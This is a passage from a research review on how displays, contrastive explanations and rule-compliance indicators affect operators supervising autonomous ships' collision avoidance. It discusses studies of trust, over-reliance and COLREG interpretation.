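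However, the layers did not improve situation awareness at all three levels, and Madsen and colleagues observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This may be because operators who can watch a prediction unfold do less to work out the encounter themselves. If so, the layers that operators like best could also make them less active supervisors, a problem closely related to over-reliance. Madsen and colleagues concluded that designers must balance the amount of information against what the user can take in. The difference from the favourable result with 34 navigators may come from the displays, the participants or the tasks, and finding out which would require an experiment that varied these separately.

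### Evidence from other kinds of automation

Experiments in other fields help explain why transparency does not always improve performance. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published up to January 2021. About half concerned military tasks, mainly with uncrewed aircraft and ground troops, and none concerned collision avoidance by ships. The effects of transparency varied with the participants' task.

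Six of the experiments asked people to respond to an agent's proposals, which is similar to the work of an operator who must accept or reject a proposed turn. In three of them, greater transparency helped people accept more of the correct proposals and reject more of the incorrect ones. None of the six found a change in workload. Greater transparency sped up people's responses in two experiments, slowed them in one and made no difference in another.

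In another five experiments, people supervised automation and intervened when necessary, and transparency tended to improve their situation awareness and performance. In the remaining six, people only monitored the automation, and transparency showed no clear benefit. Most of these six did not measure performance, since the participants had nothing to do but watch, so they are weak evidence that transparency doesn't help people monitor automation. It remains unclear whether transparency helps an operator who spends hours watching a ship that handles every encounter by itself.

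Where information appears may matter as much as what it contains. In experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson, licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. They responded faster and reported less workload when displays showed the automation's activities next to the components it controlled and they also received spoken and visual reports of those activities. In a third experiment, an agent ran the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. Operators then had no better situation awareness than with conventional displays, and they detected fewer process deviations. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra displays drew attention away from the plant, and that operators struggled to watch the plant and the agent together. The type of automation changed along with the placement, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separate screens. It is still a reason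 to draw a ship's planned track on the chart the operator already uses rather than in a separate window.

The reviewed experiments have weaknesses that also affect the maritime studies. Twelve of the 17 used students or other people without expertise in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. The choice of measure could also change the result. In one experiment, situation awareness was better when measured with SAGAT, which tests what people know about the scene, but not when people rated their own awareness in a questionnaire. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness.

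They did not combine the results statistically because the experimenters reported them in such different ways. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, did combine results from many experiments, for use in models of human performance. Researchers cite this work, along with narrative reviews, as evidence that people can use more transparent automation more accurately without taking longer to decide or perceiving a higher workload. However, Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, analysed ten studies and did not find enough evidence to conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

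These findings are compatible, because an average over ten varied experiments can be too uncertain to establish a benefit even if some displays worked well. "Task performance" can also include response time and success in secondary tasks, which may not improve when people become better at judging advice. The experiments in which people judged a system's proposals mostly favour transparency, and they are more relevant to an operator who approves individual manoeuvres than an average over every kind of task.

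### Understanding the plan and noticing an error

An operator can understand a display and still accept a bad turn. In the crossing encounter, for example, the software might fail to detect a fishing boat on the new heading. The display would then show the westbound ship in red, the words "give way" and a clear track to starboard. The operator could correctly answer every question about what the system intends and why, but would have no warning of the boat.

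Some errors are visible only on the more detailed displays. If the software planned to turn to port across the other ship's bow, even the simplest display would show the planned track. If it had mistaken the crossing for an overtaking, the wrong label would appear beside the westbound ship, but only on a display that included the analysis. No display marks the fishing boat that the system missed. An operator could find it by noticing a boat in the camera picture that has no green circle on the radar display, but this comparison requires the detection stage. Van de Merwe and colleagues add that stage last, so a designer who used only the simpler displays to save reading time would leave out the best means of finding a missed vessel.

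The maritime experiments provide little evidence on whether operators make such comparisons. Van de Merwe and colleagues excluded technical failures from their test situations and measured situation awareness, workload and comprehension time. The 2023 study by Madsen and colleagues included poor suggestions, but it reported the students' opinions, not how often they followed those suggestions. Two of the seven students said that no suggestion had been misleading.

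The experiments with proposals come closer because they counted correct rejections. But in at least two of them, participants checked each proposal against criteria or constraints that the experimenters had supplied. An operator ashore has no such list for detecting a vessel that the software has missed. In the 2023 presentation, van de Merwe left open whether supervisors can recognise that a system is operating outside the conditions it was designed for, or whether the system should warn them.

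There is also little evidence on how transparency affects trust over time. The 2022 review did not require its experiments to measure trust. Chen and colleagues describe three experiments that did. In the robot experiment, trust was highest when the display included predictions, and it did not fall significantly when the display added uncertainty. In another, trust and performance both rose as a planning agent became more transparent. In the third, information about a sensor's accuracy increased trust and improved target classification, but it also slowed decisions and increased workload. It is encouraging that higher trust came with better understanding or performance, but the participants were rating a display that was new to them. An operator who has watched the same ship for a year may look at its reasoning only when something seems wrong, and might miss an error that they would have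 caught in their first week. To test this, researchers would have to bring the same operators back over several months and include occasional errors in detection, analysis and planning.

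## Do explanations of why a manoeuvre was chosen help the operator?

A track on the chart shows that the ship will turn 40 degrees to starboard, but not why it won't slow down or turn to port instead. A decision rationale gives the reason. People who ask for a reason usually have an alternative in mind, so many researchers favour contrastive explanations, which answer the question "why this and not that?". They call the chosen action the fact and the alternative the foil. Jose and colleagues wrote software that produces such explanations for a collision-avoidance system and showed them to experienced officers.

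### From costs to a sentence

The planner in their study builds a set of candidate trajectories by adding fixed changes of course and speed to the autopilot's settings. It simulates where each candidate would take the ship, gives it several separate costs and adds them up. If S is the situation and τ is a candidate trajectory, then

total cost φ(S, τ) = f₁(S, τ) + f₂(S, τ) + … + fₙ(S, τ)

proposed trajectory τ* = the candidate with the lowest φ(S, τ)

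The planner uses seven penalties, which cover collision risk, compliance with the COLREGs, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous settings. The ship follows the lowest-penalty trajectory for five seconds, and then the planner repeats the calculation.

To explain the proposal, the software compares it with two foils. One is the original route. The other is an alternative of a kind that a navigator might consider, such as a port turn or a lower speed. The researchers chose the kind by hand for each encounter, and the software took the cheapest candidate of that kind:

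τ_alt = the candidate with the lowest φ(S, τ) among those of the chosen kind

For either foil τ′, the software calculates how much the proposal improves on it for each cost:

improvement on cost i = fᵢ(S, τ′) − fᵢ(S, τ*)

The explanation includes only the cost with the largest improvement over the foil. If the proposal has a lower total cost than the foil, at least one of its individual costs must be lower, so there is always an improvement to include.

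A cost of 80 would mean nothing to a navigator, so the software expresses collision risk as the distance at the closest point of approach (CPA), a compliance cost as the number of the COLREG rule, and a course or speed cost as the size of the change. A template turns the result into a short sentence beside the chart. The software also simulates the encounter a little way ahead so that the explanation can appear before the ship starts to turn.

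The table shows the method applied to the crossing encounter, with three invented costs and a port turn as the alternative. The passing distances follow from the ships' positions and speeds.

| | Proposal: 40° to starboard | Original route | Alternative: 40° to port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 10 | 90 | 20 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Departure from planned course | 15 | 0 | 15 |
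| Total cost | 25 | 140 | 85 |
| Distance at CPA (nautical miles) | 1.8 | 0.28 | 1.3 |

Compared with the original route, the starboard turn is better by 80 on collision risk and 50 on compliance, but worse by 15 on departure from the planned course. The operator therefore reads that the ships will pass 1.8 miles apart instead of 0.28. Compared with the port turn, the starboard turn is better by 10 on collision risk and 50 on compliance, so the operator reads that a port turn would break Rule 15 because the ship would cross ahead of the other vessel.

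The reason the operator sees depends on how the designers weighted the costs. If they had made every collision-risk cost six times larger, the planner would still propose the starboard turn. But its advantage over the port turn would be 60 for collision risk and 50 for compliance, so the operator would read only that the ships will pass 1.8 miles apart instead of 1.3, and might think the port turn was a reasonable second choice. The explanation would still be faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the calculation, but the planner's main reason need not be the one that matters most to a navigator.

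### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four mariners who held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather, two with one other vessel and two with more than one. In each encounter, they either accepted the proposed manoeuvre or took over. They could pause and rewind the videos, and the researchers did not score their decisions or speed.

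All four officers accepted the proposal in the first two encounters, and three accepted it in the fourth. In the third, where two vessels approached head-on, three of the four declined. They wanted to contact the other vessels and then take a path that would break one of the COLREGs. The planner could not propose this because it had no way to negotiate. The three officers may have understood why the planner chose its path and still thought an agreement by radio would be better, so their refusals don't show that they misunderstood the explanation. Another participant said that the comparison with an alternative made the manoeuvre in this encounter easier to accept.

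The officers also rated the explanations from 0 (bad) to 10 (good). They generally gave favourable ratings for understanding the system's reasoning, for having an alternative to compare and for the explanations overall. They were less sure that the information was enough to decide whether to accept a manoeuvre. Jose and colleagues suggest this was partly because the display lacked a camera feed and the plotting tools navigators normally use.

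The ratings also suggested a higher workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the trajectory made the reason obvious. Another thought that explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues conclude that explanations are most valuable in complicated traffic and may only add work in simple encounters, so it might be better for operators to request them when needed. This is consistent with what van de Merwe and colleagues found earlier, that navigators took longer to comprehend a display that included the system's reasoning.

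Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One saw no point in comparisons with a lower speed, since ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. Another expected explanations to be more useful on large ships than on the simulated 8-metre boat, because large ships respond slowly, which makes a poor choice harder to correct.

With four participants, the study can identify problems with the display but cannot estimate how often officers in general would find it helpful. It also had no condition without explanations, so it cannot show whether explanations improved the officers' decisions. Jose and colleagues leave that question open and warn that some of the enthusiasm may have been due to novelty.

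### Effects on understanding and trust

Researchers have tested explanations much more often in self-driving cars. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, reviewed 25 papers on road vehicles to see what ship designers could learn from them. Fourteen of the papers measured trust:

| Effect of explanations on trust | Studies |
|---|---|
| Significant increase | 5 |
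| Significant increase that depended on timing or perceived risk | 2 |
| Some increase, not significant | 6 |
| No effect | 1 |

The evidence on understanding was more consistent, since all six studies that measured it reported an increase. However, five of the six used questions the experimenters had written themselves, and people may report understanding a system better without being able to predict what it will do.

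In the five studies that compared timing, explanations given before or during a manoeuvre produced more trust than explanations given afterwards. In one of these studies, though, letting people approve the manoeuvre in advance increased their mental workload. In another experiment, with 101 participants, contrastive explanations produced more trust than ordinary causal ones.

In the experiment most relevant to calibrated trust, some of the 30 participants received an explanation of the system's limitations. When the system failed to act, these participants reacted faster and steered more safely than the others. They had learned when the system might fail, not why it chose a particular action. Ranjan and colleagues think seafarers could benefit in the same way. But navigators work in teams and are trained to judge the vehicle's decisions, unlike most people in cars.

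Explanations appeared less helpful in an experiment that included a group without them. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) analysed responses from 104 members of the public who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They received contrastive explanations, full explanations or none. On a five-point scale, median trust was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, and between 3.0 and 3.2 with full ones. Without explanations, the medians were 3.33 and 3.5, not significantly different from those of either other group. In two of the six scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation.

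Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust, and that a contrastive explanation may disappoint people if it uses an alternative they would not have considered. In one scenario, the explanation compared using a spatula to flip a pancake with tossing the pancake in the air. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which was probably what people wanted to know. The officer who dismissed comparisons with a lower speed had a similar complaint. Both cases support letting the operator choose the alternative, although an operator with little time may prefer the software to suggest one.

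Higher trust also does not necessarily lead to better performance. Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, had 180 people play an online game in which they defended cities from missiles. A software agent helped them aim, but 20 per cent of its decisions were wrong. Showing players what the agent had identified improved performance, while showing them why it was aiming at a target increased trust. Players' trust ratings did not match how long they left the aiming to the agent. A fast game is very different from a ship encounter, so these results may not apply to supervising ships.

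### Explaining systems that learn

Jose and colleagues could explain their planner easily because its designers had given it separate costs that people can understand. A system that learns collision avoidance by trial and error in simulation may have no such costs. Its neural network maps positions and speeds to a rudder angle, and even its designers cannot read the reason for a turn directly from the network.

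A common remedy is to calculate feature importance, which estimates how much each input contributed to an output. The best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), comes from a formula for dividing a payment fairly among the members of a team. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025), which describes a software library for systems that learn in this way, applies it to the score that a system gives to an action. If g is the score and d is the number of inputs, then

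importance of input j = Σ [ |A|! (d − |A| − 1)! / d! ] × [ g(A with j) − g(A) ]

The sum runs over every set A of the other inputs, where |A| is the number of inputs in A. The result is a weighted average of how much the score changes when input j is added to each set.

Suppose a system scores a starboard turn from two inputs, the other ship's distance and its bearing. The score is 0.2 on average when the system has neither input, 0.4 with distance alone, 0.5 with bearing alone and 0.9 with both.

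importance of distance = ½ (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

importance of bearing = ½ (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4

Together, bearing and distance account for the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The operator would learn that bearing mattered slightly more than distance, but not what would happen if the ship turned to port. The operator also has no instrument for checking an importance score of 0.4, whereas a stated passing distance can be checked against the radar.

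The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. With six other ships, the learned system in *Explainable AI for Ship Collision Avoidance* (Yoshioka and Hashimoto, 2024) takes in 63 numbers at each moment, which have about nine billion billion possible subsets, so software has to approximate the formula. According to *Explainable Failure Prediction and Prevention in Maritime* (2026), maritime researchers have mostly used SHAP for tasks that allow more time, such as explaining accident predictions or finding out why port inspectors detain ships.

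Yoshioka and Hashimoto took a different approach and built the explanation into the network. Their system estimates the value of an action as a sum, with one term for progress towards the destination and one for each other ship:

value of an action = value for reaching the waypoint + Σ value for avoiding ship i

The separate terms show how dangerous the system rates each ship. A second component measures the system's attention to each ship when it chooses a rudder angle. The display multiplies danger by attention to show which ships the system is manoeuvring to avoid. This would be useful in traffic like that faced by Madsen's students, who could not tell which vessels a suggested route took into account. In Ocean News' *Explainable AI for Ship Navigation Raises Trust and Decreases Human Error*, Hashimoto hopes that such explanations will earn the trust of maritime workers. The evaluation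 was a numerical experiment with simulated ships, which cannot measure trust or human error, although the headline presents improvements in both as results.

### A survey of navigators

Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, asked seafarers about explanations based on importance scores. They sent an online survey to professionals and students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy. Of the 166 people who opened it, 66 finished, about half of them captains or officers of the watch.

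The survey presented two scenarios as still images of charts and traffic. One was a clear encounter, and the other had four more vessels, a fishing boat and a buoy nearby. Respondents first assessed the situation alone. They then saw the images again with the decision of a "maritime assistant" and importance scores for speed and rudder. The researchers had prepared these decisions in advance, without a working assistant.

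Trust scores on a shortened version of the Jian scale hardly differed between the scenarios (p = 0.936). Respondents mostly disagreed that the assistant was deceptive or unreliable, but were neutral on items such as whether they could trust it. They also tended to disagree that they had changed their intentions after seeing it (median 2 out of 5).

These results cannot show whether explanations raise trust. Everyone saw the explanations, and Jirak and colleagues measured trust in the assistant only afterwards, so there is no group without explanations and no earlier rating to compare with. Trust was similar in the two scenarios, but both included explanations. The assistant was also always right, so the survey could not test whether people would trust it less when it made a mistake.

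Respondents had little reason to change their minds, and rarely did, because their own assessments generally matched the correct ones, as did the assistant's decisions. Testing whether an explanation can persuade a navigator would require cases where the navigator and the assistant disagree.

The written comments are more informative about what seafarers want from an explanation. Some respondents expected the assistant to give young officers confidence or to save time. Others worried that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves. Respondents also pointed out that sensors can fail and GPS signals can be jammed or falsified, so the assistant might apply the rules correctly but to inaccurate data.

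### Faithful explanations of a wrong picture

That last concern also applies to contrastive explanations. Every cost in the planner's formula depends on S, the situation, but the planner has only an estimate of S from its sensors. If the system missed a fishing boat on the new heading, the costs in the table would be the same, and the operator would still read that the starboard turn increases the passing distance from 0.28 to 1.8 miles. That explanation would accurately describe the calculation and be correct for the westbound ship. If the system had detected the boat, the collision risk of the starboard turn might have been 200 instead of 10, in which case the planner would have chosen a different manoeuvre.

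A wrong prediction has a similar effect. If the westbound ship reached a waypoint and turned 30 degrees to port just as the uncrewed ship began its own turn, the two would pass about 0.7 miles apart instead of 1.8. The operator could not tell this from the explanation unless it included the assumption of a steady course and speed. Jose and colleagues could not observe either problem, because they gave the planner perfect knowledge of the other vessels' positions and programmed those vessels to travel in straight lines.

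A rationale can still expose errors in the system's reasoning or in how it labels an encounter. A wrong rule number, like a wrong label on the display, would probably alert a navigator that the system had misjudged the type of encounter. If the designers had put too much weight on staying close to the planned course, the operator might read that the system chose a small turn because it deviates less, and reject that as a poor reason for passing close to another vessel.

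An operator who can choose the alternative might also be able to discover that the system has missed a vessel. Suppose the operator sees the fishing boat on camera and asks why the ship doesn't turn by only 20 degrees, which would keep it clear of the boat. The software's answer is that the ship would then pass 1.1 miles from the westbound vessel instead of 1.8. The operator should be suspicious because this answer doesn't mention the boat. But the system may still have detected it, since the software keeps its explanations short and easy to read by naming only the largest improvement. The operator would need to check the display of detected objects to find out.

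### Explanations in conversation

A spoken or typed interface would let the operator ask such questions freely. Researchers have tried this with underwater vehicles, which operators cannot watch directly. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) reports better situation awareness when operators used MIRIAM, an assistant that answers questions about a vehicle's mission, alongside a chart display. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020) reports that MIRIAM's explanations improved operators' mental models only marginally.

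MIRIAM's explanations came from a model of the vehicle's reasons rather than directly from its calculations. The researchers got this model by having an expert talk through the vehicle's behaviour (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018, *Explainable Autonomy*). This method works with any kind of software, including neural networks, but the expert may give a plausible reason that differs from the real one. Jose and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the reason from the planner's costs.

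Language models can phrase answers more flexibly, but they also introduce errors. In *Enhancing Situation Awareness through Model-Based Explanation Generation*, Gavriilidis, Konstas and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer "why", "what if" and "why not" questions about simulated marine vehicles. In the best model's answers to "why" questions, about 12 per cent of the references to places, states and behaviours did not match its input. Current models are much more capable, but an operator would still need to know whether an answer came from the planner's data.

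Hodne, Skåden and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, tested a spoken interface in a ship simulator. It let other ships and shore stations ask an autonomous ship about its intentions without calling its operator. Its answers were coherent, but people found it less trustworthy than a human officer. Some answers were wrong because the prototype was not connected to an autonomy system. Its speech also lacked natural intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate. The officers who declined the manoeuvre in the study by Jose and colleagues wanted this kind of contact with other ships. *UK trials voice for uncrewed vessels* (SWZ|Maritime, 2025) describes a British programme that began in 2025, builds on work by the company Marine AI, and aims to let uncrewed vessels talk to other ships through a language model. Sea trials are planned in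 the Plymouth and Portsmouth trial areas.

A conversation can also make people too confident in a system. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. Some explored the reasons for the advice on a dashboard and others through a chat interface. Chat brought limited improvements in understanding and trust. Both groups relied on the advice too much, and a chat interface powered by a language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that being able to explore the explanations made people overestimate how well they understood the system. Navigators might be harder to mislead because they can check a stated passing distance against the radar, but only if they have time and keep checking after a long run of correct answers.

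## How does rule compliance shape which manoeuvres operators accept?

An explanation that names a COLREG refers to a standard every navigator already knows. A rule-compliance indicator can show in a few words which rule the system is applying, which vessel gives way and which stands on, and whether the proposed manoeuvre follows the rule. In the crossing encounter it might read "Rule 15, crossing: own ship gives way, turn complies". The "GW" label and the rule numbers in the displays described earlier are parts of such an indicator. Zhang and colleagues recommend displays that trace a system's decisions to the COLREGs.

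In heavier traffic, a ship may have to give way to one vessel while standing on for another, so one line is not enough. The operator needs to see the ship's role towards each vessel and which duty the system put first.

### Why a verdict on compliance is difficult

The COLREGs rarely give quantities. Rule 8 requires a ship to act in "ample time" and with due regard to "good seamanship", phrases central to *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation* (Weber, Aylward and colleagues, 2022). According to the text reprinted in *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a change of course must also be large enough for another vessel to notice readily, and the ships must pass at a "safe distance". The rule gives no figures for these requirements in minutes, degrees or miles. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the rules date from the 1970s and address human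 seafarers, who can fill such gaps with judgement.

Even the type of encounter can be uncertain. A ship that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam is overtaking and must keep clear, while a ship slightly further forward is crossing and may have the right to stand on. In one simulated encounter near this boundary, Weber and colleagues found that a decision-support system applied the definition strictly and classified the encounter as a crossing, but some navigators treated it as an overtaking, which reverses the duty to give way. An indicator would have shown those navigators a definite role that contradicted their own reading.

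Rule 2 of the COLREGs lets a ship depart from the other rules when this is necessary to avoid immediate danger. A turn to port that breaks Rule 15 may therefore be lawful if a turn to starboard would hit a fishing boat. A red "non-compliant" label would mislead the operator in that case. A more accurate display would show both the departure from Rule 15 and the danger that justifies it.

### Turning a rule into a number

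Engineers need a measure of compliance to test collision-avoidance software, since nobody can judge thousands of simulated encounters by eye, which is the reason *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) gives for automatic evaluation. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues also worked towards such metrics in *Quantifying protocol evaluation for autonomous collision avoidance*, and describe the rules as open to some interpretation and difficult to quantify.

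One method uses temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or within a given time. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) writes the give-way and stand-on duties in this language and derives a metric from each duty for each nearby vessel. Another formula requires that the ships never collide. Its metric is the highest relative speed at which they collide, so a slow collision counts as a less serious breach than a fast one.

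A simplified give-way rule shows how the conversion works. Suppose the designers decide that the ship must always stay at least 1 nautical mile from the other vessel, and must at some point in the first five minutes have turned by at least 30 degrees. "Always" becomes a minimum over time and "at some point" becomes a maximum:

distance score = minimum over the encounter of (distance − 1) / 1

turn score = maximum over the first five minutes of (course change − 30) / 30

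compliance score = the smaller of the two

A positive score means that the ship satisfied both conditions, and its size shows by how much.

| Manoeuvre in the crossing encounter | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Distance score | Turn score | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° to starboard at once | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 40° to starboard after ten minutes | 0.85 | −0.15 | −1 | −1 |
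| No turn | 0.28 | −0.72 | −1 | −1 |

The late turn triples the passing distance but scores no better than holding course, because the combined score reflects only the worse of the two conditions. The thresholds matter even more, because the late turn would score 0.33 and count as compliant if the designers had required a passing distance of only half a mile and allowed twelve minutes for the turn. An indicator that displayed only "complies" would hide these choices. An operator with a different idea of ample time would also need to see the distance and the timing.

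### An aid that sometimes advises breaking the rule

The psychologists Christopher Wickens, Rebecca Pharmer and Benjamin Clegg have studied how people respond when a system's advice conflicts with the rules. Their student participants steer a ship on a screen while another ship approaches. The students first learn two simplified rules: the ship that has the other on its right must manoeuvre, and it should pass behind. Since the students cannot change speed, following these rules means turning right.

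In the version Pharmer and colleagues used in 2025, an aid called Caskade gives its advice 16 seconds into each encounter. The student then has 8 seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn of 15 or 30 degrees to either side. After another 6 seconds, a score appears for the passing distance, deviation from the original course and adherence to the rules. The other ship may be overtaking, crossing or meeting the student's ship, sometimes on a curved path, so its track is hard to predict.

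Caskade compares a left turn with a right turn by adding three penalties, each between 0 and 1:

total penalty = safety penalty + efficiency penalty + rule penalty

The system recommends the turn with the lower total penalty for safety, efficiency and rule compliance. The safety penalty depends on the passing distance, and the efficiency penalty depends on the deviation from course. The rule penalty is lower for right turns.

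For an example of rule-breaking advice, suppose the westbound ship in the crossing encounter starts 4 miles east and 3 miles north of the uncrewed ship, with both ships still making 12 knots. If neither turns, the uncrewed ship will cross ahead, and they will pass 0.7 miles apart. The aid compares a 30-degree turn to the right with a 15-degree turn to the left. The distances in the table are calculated from the geometry, and the penalties are invented.

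| | 30° right | 15° left |
|---|---|---|
| Passing distance (nautical miles) | 0.6, behind | 1.35, ahead |
| Safety penalty | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Efficiency penalty | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rule penalty | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The aid recommends turning left, even though this breaks the pass-behind rule. A navigator would have a third option, which is to turn right by 60 degrees and pass behind the other ship at 1.9 miles. The students could not turn that far. Their rule was also stricter than the real Rule 15, which requires the give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead only if the circumstances allow.

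If a left turn always incurs the full rule penalty, the aid recommends it only when it scores more than one point better on safety and efficiency combined. Each can contribute at most one point, so the left turn must be both safer and more efficient. The aid can recommend a right turn even when that turn's safety score is much worse.

### What the students accepted

In the first of the two 2025 experiments, 72 students used this aid, which was right in 28 of the 32 encounters that required a turn. The students knew it was imperfect but not how often it was wrong. The table covers the 28 correct recommendations and gives passing distances in screen pixels.

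| | Advice to turn right (follows the rule) | Advice to turn left (breaks the rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 82% | 61% |
| Passing distance when accepted | 63.2 | 50.9 |
| Passing distance when rejected | 24.3 | 42.7 |

The students were clearly more willing to accept advice that agreed with the rule they had learned. A second experiment, mainly about confidence displays, showed a similar preference. However, their reluctance to turn left reduced safety only slightly. Students who rejected a correct left turn passed about 8 pixels closer, compared with 39 for those who rejected a correct right turn. Tending to follow the rule was therefore fairly safe in this task, although it led the students to reject a good deal of correct advice.

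Students who rated their trust higher also tended to accept more advice. The correlation was 0.45, so trust accounted for about a fifth of the variation in acceptance. This correlation may be less precise than a sample of 72 suggests. The paper reports a correlation of 0.36 between trust and overall score as not significant, but it would be significant with 72 people. Either many students' trust ratings are missing from the analysis or the paper contains an error.

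### How much did including the rules help?

*Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance* (Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that preceded the 2025 one and used earlier versions of the aid. In the first, safety was the aid's only criterion, and it recommended whichever turn produced the greater separation. In the second, its criteria also included efficiency and the rules. In both, participants relied on the aid heavily but not completely. They tended to accept recommendations that followed the rules even where these reduced safety, especially in the second experiment.

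Pharmer and colleagues argue that acceptance of left-turn advice rose substantially after they included the rules in the algorithm and told students they had done so. The size of any increase is uncertain because their paper gives two figures for left-turn acceptance in the 2020 study, without specifying which trials either covers. The introduction gives 63 per cent, while the results section gives 48 per cent and compares it with the new figure of 61 per cent. Acceptance rose by 13 percentage points if 48 per cent is the right baseline, but did not rise if the baseline is 63 per cent.

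The lower figure may cover only correct advice and the higher one all advice, including wrong recommendations, which students in the earlier study accepted 85 per cent of the time. But including these would raise the average from 48 to 63 per cent only if about four in ten left-turn recommendations were wrong, and overall the aid was wrong about 13 per cent of the time. The figures might instead come from different experiments. The 2025 paper describes the rules as a new part of the algorithm, although the second experiment in 2020 already included them, so it is unclear which version served as the baseline.

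Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 85 per cent among the earlier students to 68 per cent among the later ones, while overall acceptance of turn advice rose from 66 to 72 per cent. The 72 per cent figure covers correct advice. If the 66 per cent figure does too, sensitivity (*d′*) rose from about −0.6 to 0.1, and the earlier students accepted wrong advice more readily than correct advice. This may be because the wrong advice was always the opposite of the best turn, so when the best turn was to the left, the wrong advice was to turn right, which agreed with the rule. The later students, as a group, did not make this mistake.

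Telling the students about the algorithm may not have caused either change. The first report of the experiment, Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance with an Imperfect Decision Aid*, describes adding both the rules and incentives. The algorithm, the students' scores and the instructions therefore changed together, and any of them could have affected acceptance:

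- The new algorithm penalised left turns, so it may have recommended them only when their advantages were easier to see. The small cost of rejecting them suggests that the advantages weren't always obvious, though.
- The students' scores now used the same three factors as the advice, which gave them more reason to follow it.
- The instructions told them that the aid had considered the rules, so they could assume that it had a good reason for breaking one.

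Only the last of these is transparency. To isolate its effect, an experimenter would have to give all participants the same aid and scoring, and tell only half that the aid considers the rules. The comparison also involved different groups of students at different times, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

It is also unclear whether the students became safer. The 2025 paper reports an improvement in its discussion of the first experiment, but its general discussion describes passing distances as equivalent to those in the earlier study. Pharmer and colleagues suggest that the aid was only slightly more accurate than an unaided person, which would leave little to gain from following it more often.

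### How navigators react to rule-based suggestions

Students who learned two rules that morning may follow them more rigidly than people who use the COLREGs at work. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) studied 19 Swedish participants, including seven final-year nautical students, two pilots and several working officers. The participants used Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), a system by the marine technology company Wärtsilä that suggests changes of course or speed. AIM bases its suggestions on the COLREGs and assumes that other ships will keep their course and speed.

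The participants worked in groups of three, each in charge of one ship in the same traffic, and completed three simulated scenarios of about 25 minutes. They had AIM in some scenarios and only conventional instruments in others. The researchers then interviewed each group together. They set AIM to act if two ships would pass within half a mile, and to suggest a manoeuvre up to 24 minutes beforehand.

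In their more detailed account, Weber and colleagues compare AIM's suggestions with the plans that participants made before each scenario. In 40 of 55 cases, the participant planned the same type of manoeuvre as AIM's main suggestion. In 23 of these 40, the participant intended to act later, and often to make a larger change. A navigator's plan can thus follow the same rule as the software's suggestion but reflect a different view of what counts as ample time.

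Participants liked AIM when it confirmed their plans, and some compared it to a co-pilot. If it disagreed with them early in a scenario, they generally criticised it strongly, soon stopped considering it useful and sometimes called it dangerous. They tolerated later disagreements more readily if it had agreed with them at first. This is a risky basis for trust, because agreement in an easy encounter is weak evidence that the system will handle a harder one correctly.

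AIM's most surprising suggestion was a turn to port with another ship approaching head-on, contrary to Rule 14. Only one participant had considered it. But the other ship was still 12 miles away, there was land to starboard, and the turn was mainly meant to overtake a third, slower ship. Weber and colleagues think the turn could count as good seamanship, or that the rule might not yet apply at such a distance. They also warn that AIM advised the approaching ship to turn to starboard, so if both crews had followed its advice, they might have created a new crossing encounter.

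Most participants seem to have overtaken the slower ship on its port side, expecting the approaching ship to turn far enough to leave room for both. Weber and colleagues observe that this too might violate the COLREGs. Three of the four officers who tested contrastive explanations also favoured a path that would break a rule. Experienced navigators therefore rely on what they expect other crews to do, and don't simply prefer the manoeuvre that follows the rules most literally. All the participants in the AIM study thought an algorithm could not have this kind of seamanship.

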